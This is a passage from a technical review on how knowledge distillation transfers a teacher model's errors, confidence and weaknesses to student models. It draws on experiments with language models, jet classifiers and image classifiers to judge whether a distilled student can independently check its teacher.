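On-policy distillation makes the question harder, because the student trains on its own text and may never write the teacher's error. The result then depends on how the loss compares the two models. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, define the two usual comparisons at each position in the text. If $p_t(v)$ and $p_s(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$, then

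$$\text{forward KL}=\sum_v p_t(v)\log\frac{p_t(v)}{p_s(v)}\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\sum_v p_s(v)\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Forward KL is large when the teacher often chooses a token that the student almost never does, so minimizing it strongly pushes the student to pick up habits that only the teacher has. Reverse KL is large when the student often chooses a token to which the teacher gives low probability, so minimizing it strongly pushes the student to drop habits that the teacher doesn't share.

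Both measures are zero when the two models are identical, so neither treats the teacher's errors as wrong. They differ in how fast the student moves. Consider a single decision at which the teacher errs with probability $q$ and the student with probability $p$. The student's log-odds of erring, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, change at a rate proportional to

$$\text{forward: } q-p\qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

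The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny when the student almost never makes the error. With $q=20\%$ and $p=0.07\%$, forward KL pushes the student towards the error almost fifty times as hard as reverse KL does.

### Injecting an error into the teacher

Li and colleagues tested this prediction on a task where a model reads eight numbered items and returns a list of eight scores. They fine-tuned each teacher on lists from which they had removed the last score with a probability of 0.2. They then distilled each student once with forward KL and once with reverse KL, both on student-written text, for 42 training steps of 128 prompts each. The teachers ended 19–22% of their lists one score early, while the students did so on at most one sample in 808. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned students directly on the teacher's text for 71 steps.

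The table shows how far the students' error rate rose, in percentage points.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B from 4B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3, 3B from 8B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B from 9B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B from 9B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
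| Qwen3.5, 4B from 9B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3, 7B from 32B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

Students trained on the teacher's text ended lists early about as often as the teacher did. Forward KL raised the students' rate of this error by 13 to 23 points. Reverse KL barely raised it, even though it brought the students closer to the teacher elsewhere. The two methods differed in the same way for a repeated item number and for two errors in database queries. Reverse KL did not pass on the early endings even when they were made more common in the teacher. With a teacher that ended 78% of its lists early, forward KL raised the student's rate by 63 points and reverse KL left it at zero.

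The students did not always copy the whole error. One teacher sometimes added a fixed sentence after a database query. Students trained with forward KL learned to keep writing after the query, but none of their 1,444 faulty outputs contained the teacher's sentence. In another test, the teacher replaced an item number with a made-up code ten tokens long, and the students learned to write a made-up code, but never the teacher's. This difference helps if a checker answers the question itself, because two different wrong answers still produce a disagreement.

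To test whether the small gradient at the error decision limited transfer under reverse KL, Li and colleagues changed the gradient's size at that decision only. When they scaled it up to match forward KL's, without changing its direction, the students picked up the error in every run for both model pairs tested. When they scaled forward KL's gradient down to reverse KL's size, transfer fell by about half for Qwen3 and to zero for Llama. This is good evidence that the student's own probability of erring controls the transfer.

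It also shows how easily the protection is lost. For Qwen3, tripling reverse KL's gradient at the error decision was enough to pass the error on. A loss of 95% reverse KL and 5% forward KL also passed it on, raising the error rate by almost 10 points. Someone told only that a checker came from "on-policy distillation" doesn't know which of these cases applies.

### When reverse KL passes errors on

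With five times as many training steps, 3 of 8 Qwen3 students trained with reverse KL acquired the error and made it about as often as the teacher. The other five almost never made it. On the same task, 2 of 8 Olmo students and 1 of 24 Llama students acquired it. The formula above, fitted to these experiments, ruled out transfer within that many steps, so developers cannot use it to determine how much training is safe.

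Reverse KL gives even less protection if the student already makes the error occasionally. In a Qwen3 student that started with the error in 0.11% of its outputs, the error rate rose by almost 12 points within the original 42 steps, while in one that started at 0.05% it rose by only 1. For a Qwen3.5 student, the threshold for a large rise was between 0.09% and 0.33%. This is probably the most important limit on using a student as a checker, because unrelated models tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so a small student will often already make some of its teacher's natural errors at rates far above 0.1%. The injected error was unusual because the student almost never made it at the start.

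A rare error can also spread through a related decision that the student makes often. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, describe how an update at one point in a text changes predictions at others. To a first approximation, the logits at point $x$ change by

$$\Delta z(x)\approx\eta\sum_s \mu(s)\,K(x,s)\,B(s)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu(s)$ is how often training visits point $s$, and $B(s)$ is the change that would reduce the loss there. The kernel $K(x,s)$ measures how closely the logits at $x$ and $s$ move together because the network uses the same parameters for both. Even if training almost never visits $x$, frequent training at a closely linked $s$ can change the student's output at $x$.

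Li and colleagues paired a student that often ran past the end of a list, but never stopped early, with a teacher that had been given the opposite error. The teacher sometimes stopped early but never ran over. Distillation with reverse KL taught the student to stop running over, but also raised its rate of stopping early from zero to 9%. A teacher without the injected error corrected the overruns just as well, and its student never stopped early. Li and colleagues suggest that a similar link between behaviors might explain how models pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

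Habits that have little to do with the question may spread easily for the same reason, since a model repeats them on almost every input. *When Teachers Mislead* (2026) found that on-policy students pick up a teacher's language habits, formatting and stock patterns of reasoning from scores that depend only weakly on the prompt. Li and colleagues ran an exploratory test on mathematics problems, with about 57 times as much training as in the main experiments. Their students adopted most of the teacher's characteristic phrases, including some that were absent from the students' samples before training. So the near-zero figures in the table, which come from one isolated decision and a short training run, don't apply to a teacher's behaviour in general.

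Developers often test a model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and can miss an error the student has inherited. If a student ends its list early 20% of the time, continuing is still the more probable choice, so its greedy output looks perfect. Qwen3's greedy lists stayed almost entirely valid, while its sampled lists contained the error at close to the teacher's rate. With Llama and Olmo, greedy decoding revealed some of the damage. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking distilled students on sampled outputs as well.

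Training a student well is harder with reverse KL than with forward KL. In experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, average accuracy with forward KL stayed between 71% and 73% across all the settings they compared, while with reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. However, Li and colleagues found reverse-KL students that matched the forward-KL ones in quality and made far fewer of the teacher's errors, so a careful developer need not give up accuracy to reduce inherited errors.

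### Overconfidence

A student can learn the teacher's confidence along with its answers. This matters for a checker because some systems pass a case to a person only when the checker is unsure. If the student shares both an error and the teacher's confidence in it, these systems won't pass that case to a person.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that when a student language model is confident, its confidence matches the teacher's. Students trained only on the teacher's top choice were mostly overconfident, as expected, since the top choice is the same whether the teacher gave it 51% or 99%. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reduced overconfidence in image classifier teachers by adjusting their temperature. The resulting students were more accurate, and their confidence was closer to their actual accuracy.

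The problem can be worse if the teacher is given information that the student will not have. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied self-distillation, where the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher is also given a worked solution or other help. The solution can justify the teacher's confidence, but the student learns to express the same confidence without it.

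In the experiments, average confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and distillation method. One Qwen3 student answered science questions with an average confidence of 97% and got 49% right. Before distillation, the model was 90% confident and 31% accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 points to 48. It also shrank in the other seven combinations, because accuracy rose more than confidence did. These results support the claim that distillation raises confidence, but not the claim that it made these models more overconfident.

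Zhang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate as the training target. The same Qwen3 student's average confidence then fell from 97% to 38%, slightly too low, so its certainty had come from the training target. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that researchers have barely tested whether good calibration carries over to student models that act as agents over many steps.

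### When the teacher follows the student's mistake

In the example of ice cubes in a frying pan, the teacher did not penalise the student's wrong final answer, because the preceding tokens made it predictable. A teacher that continues a flawed text may also repeat the flaw.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how well a teacher could finish a student's partial solutions. A 1.7-billion-parameter student attempted mathematics problems, and the researchers cut its solutions off at eight points, from before the first word to seven eighths of the way through. A 4-billion-parameter teacher then finished the solution 16 times from each cut. For 85 failed attempts on problems the teacher could usually solve by itself, its accuracy fell from 82% when it started from scratch to 29% when it continued from the latest cut. The share of its answers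 that matched the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%.

The length of the text does not explain the drop, because the teacher's accuracy never fell below 93% when the student's solution was correct, wherever that solution was cut. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also found a marked decline over the course of incorrect solutions. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found such a decline on competition problems with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, so even a much larger model can follow a small one's mistakes.

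If a teacher follows a student's mistake, distillation may reward the student for making it. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong solutions that a student had written to the same question. On mathematics, the wrong solution had the lower distillation loss for about 22% to 39% of questions, depending on the models and the test. On one set of difficult knowledge questions, this figure reached 66% with the largest Qwen3 teacher, higher than with the two smaller ones.

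The overall harm to the student is less clear. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on problems those students often failed. The gap to the teacher narrowed during training, but accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted. The same training method improved a weaker student by 4.6 points on easier problems. However, the main test had only 30 problems, and three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by 0, −7 and −20 points. The untrained student's score varied between 40% and 47%, so a baseline score that was high by chance could have made several of the changes look negative at once.

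Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, reported a result that seems to conflict with this finding. They compared the teacher's guidance with an ideal training signal and found that the guidance was closer to the ideal on the student's incorrect answers than on its correct ones. Both findings can be true. A correct answer leaves little to improve, so the teacher's signal there is mostly noise, while an incorrect answer may get useful guidance before the mistake and poor guidance after it.

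The same weakness could affect a checker that sees the original reasoning. In the experiments, a teacher read a student's text, whereas a distilled checker reads its teacher's, so the figures don't carry over directly. But there is little reason to expect the smaller model to resist a flawed argument better, and its training has made it assign a higher probability to the teacher's way of arguing. If the checker must produce its own answer, showing it only the question and comparing the two answers afterwards is safer.

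Finding errors in a solution is a different task from finishing it. In the critique-guided study, 73% to 81% of the errors the teacher listed in the student's unfinished solutions were real, and this share was about as high for solutions that usually misled the teacher as for those that didn't. The teacher could therefore recognise a mistake that it would have followed when finishing the solution. If the checker has to read the reasoning, it is probably better to ask it explicitly for errors than for the final answer.

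These percentages measure the share of listed errors that were real, so they don't give the teacher's catch rate, which is the share of real errors it listed. A second language model judged which listed errors were real. All the solutions in the test were wrong, so the false-alarm rate on correct solutions is also unknown.

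## How many of the teacher's errors a student repeats

Planted errors show that a student can copy its teacher, but not how often it copies the errors a teacher makes naturally. Researchers can measure this by counting how many of those natural errors the distilled student repeats and how many a control student repeats.

### Thirty pairs of jet classifiers

Agarwal and colleagues give the most direct counts of the teacher's errors that a student repeats. When protons collide at the Large Hadron Collider, they produce sprays of particles called jets. A classifier has to pick out the jets that come from top quarks and reject background jets, which come from lighter quarks or gluons and are far more common in real collisions.

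The five students have about 200,000 parameters each, roughly a tenth as many as most of the six teachers. Every classifier gives each jet a score, and Agarwal and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it accepted half of the real top jets. They counted the background jets each classifier accepted as false positives. Setting the thresholds this way means a student can't repeat more of its teacher's false positives just because its threshold is looser.

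The table shows the results for the strongest teacher, a pretrained transformer called ParT-f.t., and a plain transformer student. The students' counts are averages over three training runs.

| Background jets | Control student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the student and the teacher | 211 | 235 |
| Accepted by the student only | 303 | 100 |
| All the student's false positives | 514 | 335 |
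| Share of these that the teacher also accepts | 41% | 70% |
| Approximate catch rate | 33% | 25% |

The catch rates depend on the teacher's total number of false positives, which follows from the published rejection rates. The control student accepts 514 background jets, or one in 393, so the test set contains 393 × 514 ≈ 202,000 background jets. The teacher accepts one in 644, or about 314. The control student rejects 103 of those and the distilled student rejects 79. The catch rates could be off by about two points, because the teacher's rate is an average over three runs and the students learned only from the first. But whatever the exact total is, the distilled student repeats 24 more of the teacher's errors than the control student does.

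Distillation therefore made the student more accurate but worse at checking the teacher. It removed a third of the student's false positives, but the distilled student caught fewer of the teacher's false positives than the control student did. If physicists kept only the jets that both the teacher and the student accept, 211 background jets would get through with the control student and 235 with the distilled one. The control student would probably also discard more real top jets, which these counts don't include.

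The rise from 41% to 70% overstates the effect. If distillation had removed the same 203 errors that the teacher doesn't make and left the 211 shared errors unchanged, the share would still have risen to 68%. Almost all of the increase comes from removing errors the teacher doesn't make, which doesn't affect the catch rate.

Most of the repeated errors would have occurred without distillation. The control student accepts only one background jet in 393 overall, but it accepts two thirds of those that the teacher accepts. These jets must be hard for both models. At least 24 of the distilled student's 235 repeated errors are inherited. The number could be higher, because 24 is the net difference between the two students, and the distilled student may have avoided some errors that the control student repeated.

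The distilled student also raises fewer false alarms. A person reviewing every background jet on which teacher and student disagree would review 406 jets with the control student and find 103 teacher errors. With the distilled student, she would review 179 and find 79. The control student is the better choice here only if missing an error is more than about eight times as bad as a needless review. These counts again leave out the top jets, on which the models will also disagree.

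The other teachers give similar results. The next table averages over the five students and estimates each teacher's false positives in the same way.

| Teacher | Its false positives | Repeated by control students | Repeated by distilled students | Catch rate, control | Catch rate, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParT | 513 | 330 | 373 | 36% | 27% |
| MIParT | 433 | 324 | 354 | 25% | 18% |
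| L-GATr | 383 | 275 | 299 | 28% | 22% |
| L-GATr-slim | 373 | 267 | 286 | 28% | 23% |
| OmniLearned-S | 370 | 244 | 265 | 34% | 28% |
| ParT-f.t. | 314 | 214 | 235 | 32% | 25% |

The distilled student repeated between 6 and 67 more of the teacher's false positives than its control did, depending on the pair. The 30 comparisons are not fully independent, because each control student is the baseline for all six teachers, but an increase in all 30 is unlikely to be due to chance.

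The student's architecture seems to matter less after distillation. Among the control students, the small version of ParT repeated 347 of the ParT teacher's errors, while the four with different designs repeated 311 to 331. After distillation from ParT, all five repeated 370 to 378, so a different design no longer made the student more independent of the teacher.

### Whether the student copies its own teacher

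A student might repeat more of a teacher's errors simply because it has become a better classifier. Some background jets look so much like top jets that any good classifier will mistake them for top jets, so a better student would share more errors with all strong teachers, including those it never learned from.

To test whether students copy their own teacher, Agarwal and colleagues looked at background jets that one teacher accepted and another rejected. A student was more likely to accept such a jet if its own teacher did. Either teacher would have improved the student, so improvement alone does not explain the difference. This is good evidence that at least some of the extra shared errors are inherited.

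The students also inherited errors in the other direction, where the teacher mistook real top jets for background. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the real top jets into ten groups by how confident the teacher was in the correct answer. In the group where it was least confident, the teacher mistook about half the jets for background. The control student did better than the teacher on this group, and distillation made the student repeat more of the teacher's mistakes. In almost every other group, distillation improved the student's results.

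In all of these groups, two distilled students with quite different designs gave almost the same average predictions because both had learned from the same teacher. Students of one teacher may therefore not give independent predictions, although averages can hide differences on individual jets.

Even so, no student copied its teacher completely. The distilled students rejected about a quarter of their teachers' false positives. Such deviations are common, and *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) suggests that they can help the student.

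### Imitating the teacher's internal representations

If matching the teacher's outputs weakens a checker, matching its internal workings may weaken it further. *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations* (Aguilar, Ling and colleagues, 2019) compared two six-layer students that judged whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Their teacher was BERT, a twelve-layer language model. One student learned only from the teacher's soft labels, while the other also learned to match the teacher's internal activity, including how strongly BERT relates each word to the others.

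The teacher was wrong on 3,463 of about 40,000 pairs. The student trained only on soft labels repeated 2,231 of these errors, for a catch rate of 36%. The student that also matched the teacher's internals repeated 2,713, for a catch rate of 22%. But this second student was more accurate overall (91.4% against 90.6%) and had half the false-alarm rate (2.1% against 4.2%).

These counts show that two distilled students of the same size, with accuracies less than one point apart, can differ greatly in how well they catch the teacher's errors. As in the jet study, closer imitation made the student more accurate but less likely to catch those errors. Both students learned from the teacher, so the counts don't show how many errors a control student would have repeated.

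### When the teacher has little to pass on

A study by Mason-Williams and colleagues covers many more settings, with 4,189 models for images, sound and text. In most of the experiments, the student had the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher, so it could in principle have become an exact copy. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared the students with two kinds of control. One started from the same weights but learned only from the true labels, with the examples in a different order. The other was the equal-probabilities control described earlier. They counted knowledge as transferred only if most of their measures of similarity to the teacher were significantly higher for the student than for both controls.

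Even when a student passed this test, the effect was often tiny. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, distilled students disagreed with one teacher on 15.1% of the test images, compared with 15.3% for ordinary control students. The teacher had classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so its soft labels for those images added almost nothing to the true labels. It misclassified 39% of the test images, but the soft labels used to train the students contained little trace of those errors.

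The result changed when the researchers randomly distorted the training images, which prevents a model from memorising them. The teacher's accuracy fell to 84% on the training images but rose from 61% to 64% on the test images. Its distilled students disagreed with it on 13.6% of the test images, compared with 19.6% for the ordinary controls. Where the teacher was wrong, the students' rate of agreement with it was about 12 percentage points higher than the controls', up from about 0.2 points without the distortions.

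A better teacher passed on far more of its errors because its soft labels contained more information about how it classifies images. Whether the teacher had memorised the distillation data matters when choosing a checker. A teacher that labels new data has not memorised it, so its students are probably more like those in the second experiment than those in the first.

In the same experiment, some students were trained without the teacher, with half the weight on the true labels and half on equal probabilities for every label. They reached an accuracy of 65.7%, against at most 64.4% for the distilled students, and disagreed with the teacher on 24.0% of the images. Someone who has enough true labels might therefore get a more accurate and more independent checker by leaving the teacher out. On the larger ImageNet set, however, distillation raised a small student's accuracy from 68.0% to 70.3%,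 while the best result with equal probabilities was 68.4%.

### Student size and temperature

Smaller students seem to inherit fewer errors, but they also gain less from the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained text models to predict the next character in Shakespeare and varied the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. The extra agreement on the teacher's wrong predictions was more than five times as large for the widest student as for the narrowest, while the extra agreement on correct predictions was about 2.4 times as large.

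A student may be too small to copy anything from its teacher. In the jet study, distillation neither brought a transformer with about a thousand parameters closer to its teacher nor made it more accurate. Its independence would be of little use for checking the teacher, because it accepted more than five times as many background jets as the teacher did.

Raising the temperature also reduced transfer. With a text student half as wide as its teacher, agreement on the teacher's wrong predictions rose by at most 6.3 points at $T=1$, 3.8 at $T=2$ and 2.2 at $T=4$. But the corresponding gains on correct predictions shrank from 1.9 points to 0.9 and then 0.1, and accuracy fell slightly. Mason-Williams and colleagues omit the usual factor $T^2$ from their loss formula, though they mention it elsewhere. If they also omitted it in the experiments, raising the temperature simply reduced the teacher's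 weight, and a developer could get a similar effect by lowering $\alpha$.

### A planted spelling mistake

To test whether one specific error would carry over, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on the Shakespeare text with every "the" changed to "tha". The students learned from this teacher and from normal text. The researchers then counted how often each model completed "th" as "tha" or "the".

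| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control student | 106 | 665 |
| Distilled, $\alpha=0.1$ | 106 | 676 |
| Distilled, $\alpha=0.5$ | 199 | 583 |
| Distilled, $\alpha=0.9$ | 436 | 344 |

The control student also produced "tha", presumably because words such as "that" begin with it. The distilled student behaved like the control when the weight on the teacher was 0.1, but wrote "tha" almost as often as the teacher when the weight was 0.9. A student trained with a weight of 0.9 on equal probabilities instead of the teacher's wrote it only 127 times, so this teacher's soft labels caused the change. The error was easy to copy, though, because it involved one of the most common words in English.

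The result at $\alpha=0.5$ shows a limit of the earlier threshold, which was worked out for a single example with one true label. In normal text, "th" can be followed by "e", "a" or other letters, so the true labels are divided among them. A teacher that adds probability to "a" can then change some predictions to "a", even if its weight is too small to do so when the true labels all agree.

### Whether errors transfer more readily than correct answers

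Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that substantial transfer favours the teacher's errors. In the experiment with distorted images, agreement rose by about 12 points where the teacher was wrong. The gain where it was right follows from the other figures. The teacher was right on 64% of the images, and overall agreement rose by 6 points, from 80.4% to 86.4%. Since

$$0.64\times 2.6+0.36\times 12\approx 6$$

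agreement on correct answers rose by about 2.6 points. Errors therefore seem to transfer more than four times as readily.

Two good classifiers already agree on most of the answers that the teacher gets right, so agreement on those answers has little room to rise. It is fairer to compare the share of disagreements that distillation removed. Overall, disagreements fell from 19.6% of the images to 13.6%, a reduction of 31%. Suppose that distillation removed 31% of disagreements whether or not the teacher was right. A 12-point gain in agreement on the teacher's wrong answers would then mean that the control student had disagreed with 39% of them. To match the overall figure of 19.6%, the control student must also have disagreed with about 8.5% of the correct answers. Removing 31% of those disagreements would raise agreement on the correct answers by 2.6 points.

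The whole asymmetry can therefore arise even if distillation removes the same share of disagreements on right and wrong answers. The starting levels of 39% and 8.5% are assumptions, but they are consistent with the models' accuracies. Other possible starting levels would mean that distillation removed a larger share of the disagreements on wrong answers, or of those on right ones.

The jet study allows an exact comparison because it counts disagreements separately for the teacher's correct answers and its errors. For the transformer student and ParT-f.t., distillation removed 67% of the disagreements on background jets that the teacher classified correctly, but only 23% of those on its false positives. Across all 30 pairs, distillation removed 41% to 69% of the disagreements where the teacher was right and about 6% to 33% where it was wrong. The true labels probably contributed to this difference,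 since they match the teacher's correct answers and contradict its errors.

The question pairs show the same pattern. The student that also matched BERT's internals disagreed with the teacher 50% less often than the student trained only on soft labels when the teacher was right, and 39% less often when it was wrong. Neither student was trained on true labels.

Measured in percentage points, however, errors appear to transfer more than correct answers even in the jet results. Agreement rose by about 8 points on the teacher's false positives and by only 0.1 points on the background jets the teacher classified correctly, where agreement was already above 99.8%. Whether errors appear to transfer more therefore depends largely on the measure. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the distillation loss pulling the student towards the teacher's wrong answers. But the loss pulls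 the student towards the teacher's correct answers in the same way, so it doesn't explain why errors would transfer more.

When a student disagrees with its teacher less often, this matters for checking even if the student treats the teacher's errors no differently from its correct answers. In the example with equal treatment, the share of the teacher's errors on which the student disagrees falls from 39% to 27%. Someone who reviews only the disagreements would miss 12 more of every 100 errors.

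### Rare and difficult classes

A student's average accuracy can also hide classes on which distillation makes the student less accurate. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) compared distilled image classifiers with controls trained on the true labels alone. In one ImageNet experiment, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but accuracy on the ten hardest classes fell by 2.6. Accuracy on the hardest classes fell in all six combinations of teacher and student size, by 0.4 to 3.8 points.

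Rare classes can be especially vulnerable. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, distillation improved accuracy even on the hardest class. When the researchers removed training images to make some classes rare, distillation still raised average accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the hardest class by 1.5 points. Rare classes do not always lead to this loss. In a version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes, distillation raised accuracy on the hardest class by 4.4 points.

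The same problem can affect groups of people. Lukasik and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Distillation raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 for Black women.

To see why, they divided the classes in the version of CIFAR-100 with rare classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of them, the teacher on average gave a wrong class more probability than the true one. The student was generally even less accurate than the teacher on these five groups, so it appeared to inherit the teacher's weaknesses and amplify them.

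These results are less direct evidence than the jet counts. The "hardest" classes are those where each model does worst, so they may differ between the distilled student and its control. Lower accuracy on a class also doesn't prove that the student repeats the teacher's wrong answers. Still, a checker that gets worse where the teacher is weak is unlikely to catch many errors there, and average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

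Lukasik and colleagues also tested a remedy that trusts the teacher less on classes where it does badly. Instead of one weight $\alpha$ for all classes, each class $y$ gets its own. Let $\bar p_y$ be the average probability that the teacher gives to the correct answer on held-out examples of that class, and let $L$ be the number of classes. Their rule simplifies to

$$\alpha_y=\max\left(0,\frac{L\bar p_y-1}{L-1}\right)$$

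With 100 classes, if the teacher gives the correct answer an average probability of 80%, the weight is 0.80. If the average is 30%, the weight is 0.29. Any class with an average below about 50% has a weight below 0.5, so at a temperature of 1 the true label always has the highest probability in the blended target.

The table shows how the remedy affected accuracy.

| Dataset and classes | Control | Ordinary distillation | Class-specific weights |
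|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 with rare classes, all | 43.2% | 45.4% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 with rare classes, hardest 10 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| ImageNet, all | 76.4% | 76.4% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet, hardest 10 | 23.6% | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet with rare classes, all | 45.4% | 46.0% | 46.2% |
| ImageNet with rare classes, hardest 100 | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The remedy worked best on CIFAR-100 with rare classes, where it more than reversed the damage. On ordinary ImageNet, it recovered most of the accuracy lost on the hardest classes. On ImageNet with rare classes, it did not help the hardest classes, perhaps because too few held-out examples were available to estimate the teacher's reliability. On ordinary CIFAR-100, randomly reassigning the weights among the classes lowered accuracy on the ten hardest from 56.6% to 53.1%, so the benefit depended on reducing the weight for the right classes.

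Lukasik and colleagues measured accuracy, so it is uncertain how much the remedy would raise the catch rate. The remedy also can't remove a blind spot that cuts across classes. For example, the skin-cancer classifier that relies on pen marks would get a high weight for cancers if most cancers in its data had marks, but its student would still learn to overlook the unmarked ones. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) objects more generally that such weighting schemes still aim to make the student imitate the teacher.

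## Where students depart from their teachers

In some experiments, students disagree with their teachers on more than a fifth of inputs. This might suggest that they are independent enough to check their teachers, even though they learned by imitating them.

### How loosely students copy

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained students under conditions that favored exact copying of the teacher. The students learned only from the teacher's soft labels, without true labels, and many had the same architecture as the teacher. Stanton and colleagues measured fidelity mainly by how often student and teacher agreed on test inputs.

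On an easy task, the student copied its teacher closely. The teacher, a small digit classifier, was trained on only 200 images, so it got about 15% of the test digits wrong. When the student was trained on enough images labelled by the teacher, the two agreed on more than 99% of the test digits, so the student must have repeated more than nine in ten of the teacher's errors.

On harder tasks, the students fell well short of matching their teachers. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, agreement between a teacher and a student of the same design stayed below 80%, even with 50,000 artificial images added to the training data. When the teacher was a group of five networks, agreement reached 86% with the best training recipe. For students of the same design as their teachers, agreement was 86.5% in classifying film reviews and 85.5% on ImageNet.

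These gaps came mainly from optimisation, since the students did not match the teacher even on the images they trained on. In a simplified experiment, a student agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. Extra training data helped only a little. A lack of capacity can't explain the gaps, because a student with the teacher's architecture could in principle match the teacher perfectly.

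A student with the teacher's own weights would match it perfectly, but training produced a near-perfect match only when the student started close to those weights. Starting from 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights led to nearly 100% agreement, while starting from 25% teacher weights did not. Agreement on test images was 77% whether or not the student started from the same random weights as the teacher.

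Even when students agreed with their teacher, copying explained little of the agreement. Stanton and colleagues found that students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, cite this and similar work as evidence that distilled students rarely make the same errors as their teachers. If that were right, a student could be a good checker of its teacher.

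### Why departures can make a student more accurate

The film-review student was right 80.4% of the time and its teacher 79.4%, although random departures from a teacher would usually make a student less accurate. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* traces such gains to a regular pattern in the departures. In more than 20 image and text settings, it compares the probability the teacher assigns to its top answer with the probability the student assigns to that same answer. Students typically exaggerated how confident or unsure the teacher was. They assigned the answer even less probability where the teacher was unsure on image tasks, and even more where the teacher was confident on most language tasks.

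The proposed cause is that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. In linear regression, a model trained for a time $t$ has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern with strength $\lambda$. A student trained on that model's outputs can learn only a fraction of what the teacher learned, so it ends up with

$$(1-e^{-\lambda t_{\text{teacher}}})(1-e^{-\lambda t_{\text{student}}})$$

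For example, suppose a teacher has learned 95% of a strong pattern and 26% of one a tenth as strong. A student trained for the same time learns 90% of the strong pattern but only 7% of the weak one.

Students can benefit from learning a teacher's weak patterns even more weakly when those patterns are mistakes. A wrong training label usually affects a single example, so a network learns it slowly. In an experiment with deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-100 images, the teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels and the student had even less. The student gained 3% in accuracy over a teacher with the same architecture.

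A student may correct some errors that its teacher picked up from noisy labels. But the teacher tends to be unsure about these, so many could have been found from its own confidence, without a second model. The student is more likely to inherit a blind spot based on a strong pattern, such as pen marks beside most of the cancers in a dataset. Useful patterns can also be weak. On CIFAR-100, distillation helped when the teacher had fitted all of the training data, but hurt when it had fitted only half.

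### Weaknesses that carry over

A student can resemble its teacher in specific ways even when their overall agreement is low. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, looked for such similarities with adversarial images, which contain changes too small for a person to notice but chosen to make a particular classifier fail. They altered 5,000 ImageNet test images to fool each teacher, kept the ones that succeeded (about 85%), and showed them to distilled students and to control students.

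The table shows how often the images fooled each student. One kind of distilled student learned from soft labels, and the other learned to match the teacher's internal activity at one layer. Both also learned from the true labels.

| Teacher and student | Control student | Soft labels | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 44% | 52% | 48% |
| VGG19 to VGG11 | 62% | 70% | 80% |
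| VGG19 to ResNet18 | 36% | 43% | 48% |
| ViT to ResNet18 | 22% | 22% | 23% |

For the first three pairs, distillation made students more vulnerable to images designed for a network whose weights they had never had access to. To rule out a general loss of robustness, Ojha and colleagues attacked the VGG11 students with images designed for an unrelated network. These fooled the soft-label student 71% of the time and the control 69%, so most of the increase in the table came from the teacher's particular weakness. Students also became more vulnerable when distillation had not made them more accurate. (These figures are not quite the complement of a catch rate, because a fooled student may choose a different wrong answer from the teacher's.)

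In the last pair, a transformer taught a convolutional network, and the weakness did not carry over. Ojha and colleagues gave this transformer only a fifth of the weight of the true labels, but VGG19 passed its weakness to VGG11 at the same low weight, so the difference in design probably mattered. It would still be risky to rely on such a difference for protection. In the jet experiment, which gave the teacher more than twice the weight of the true labels, classifiers of five designs repeated almost equal numbers of one teacher's errors.

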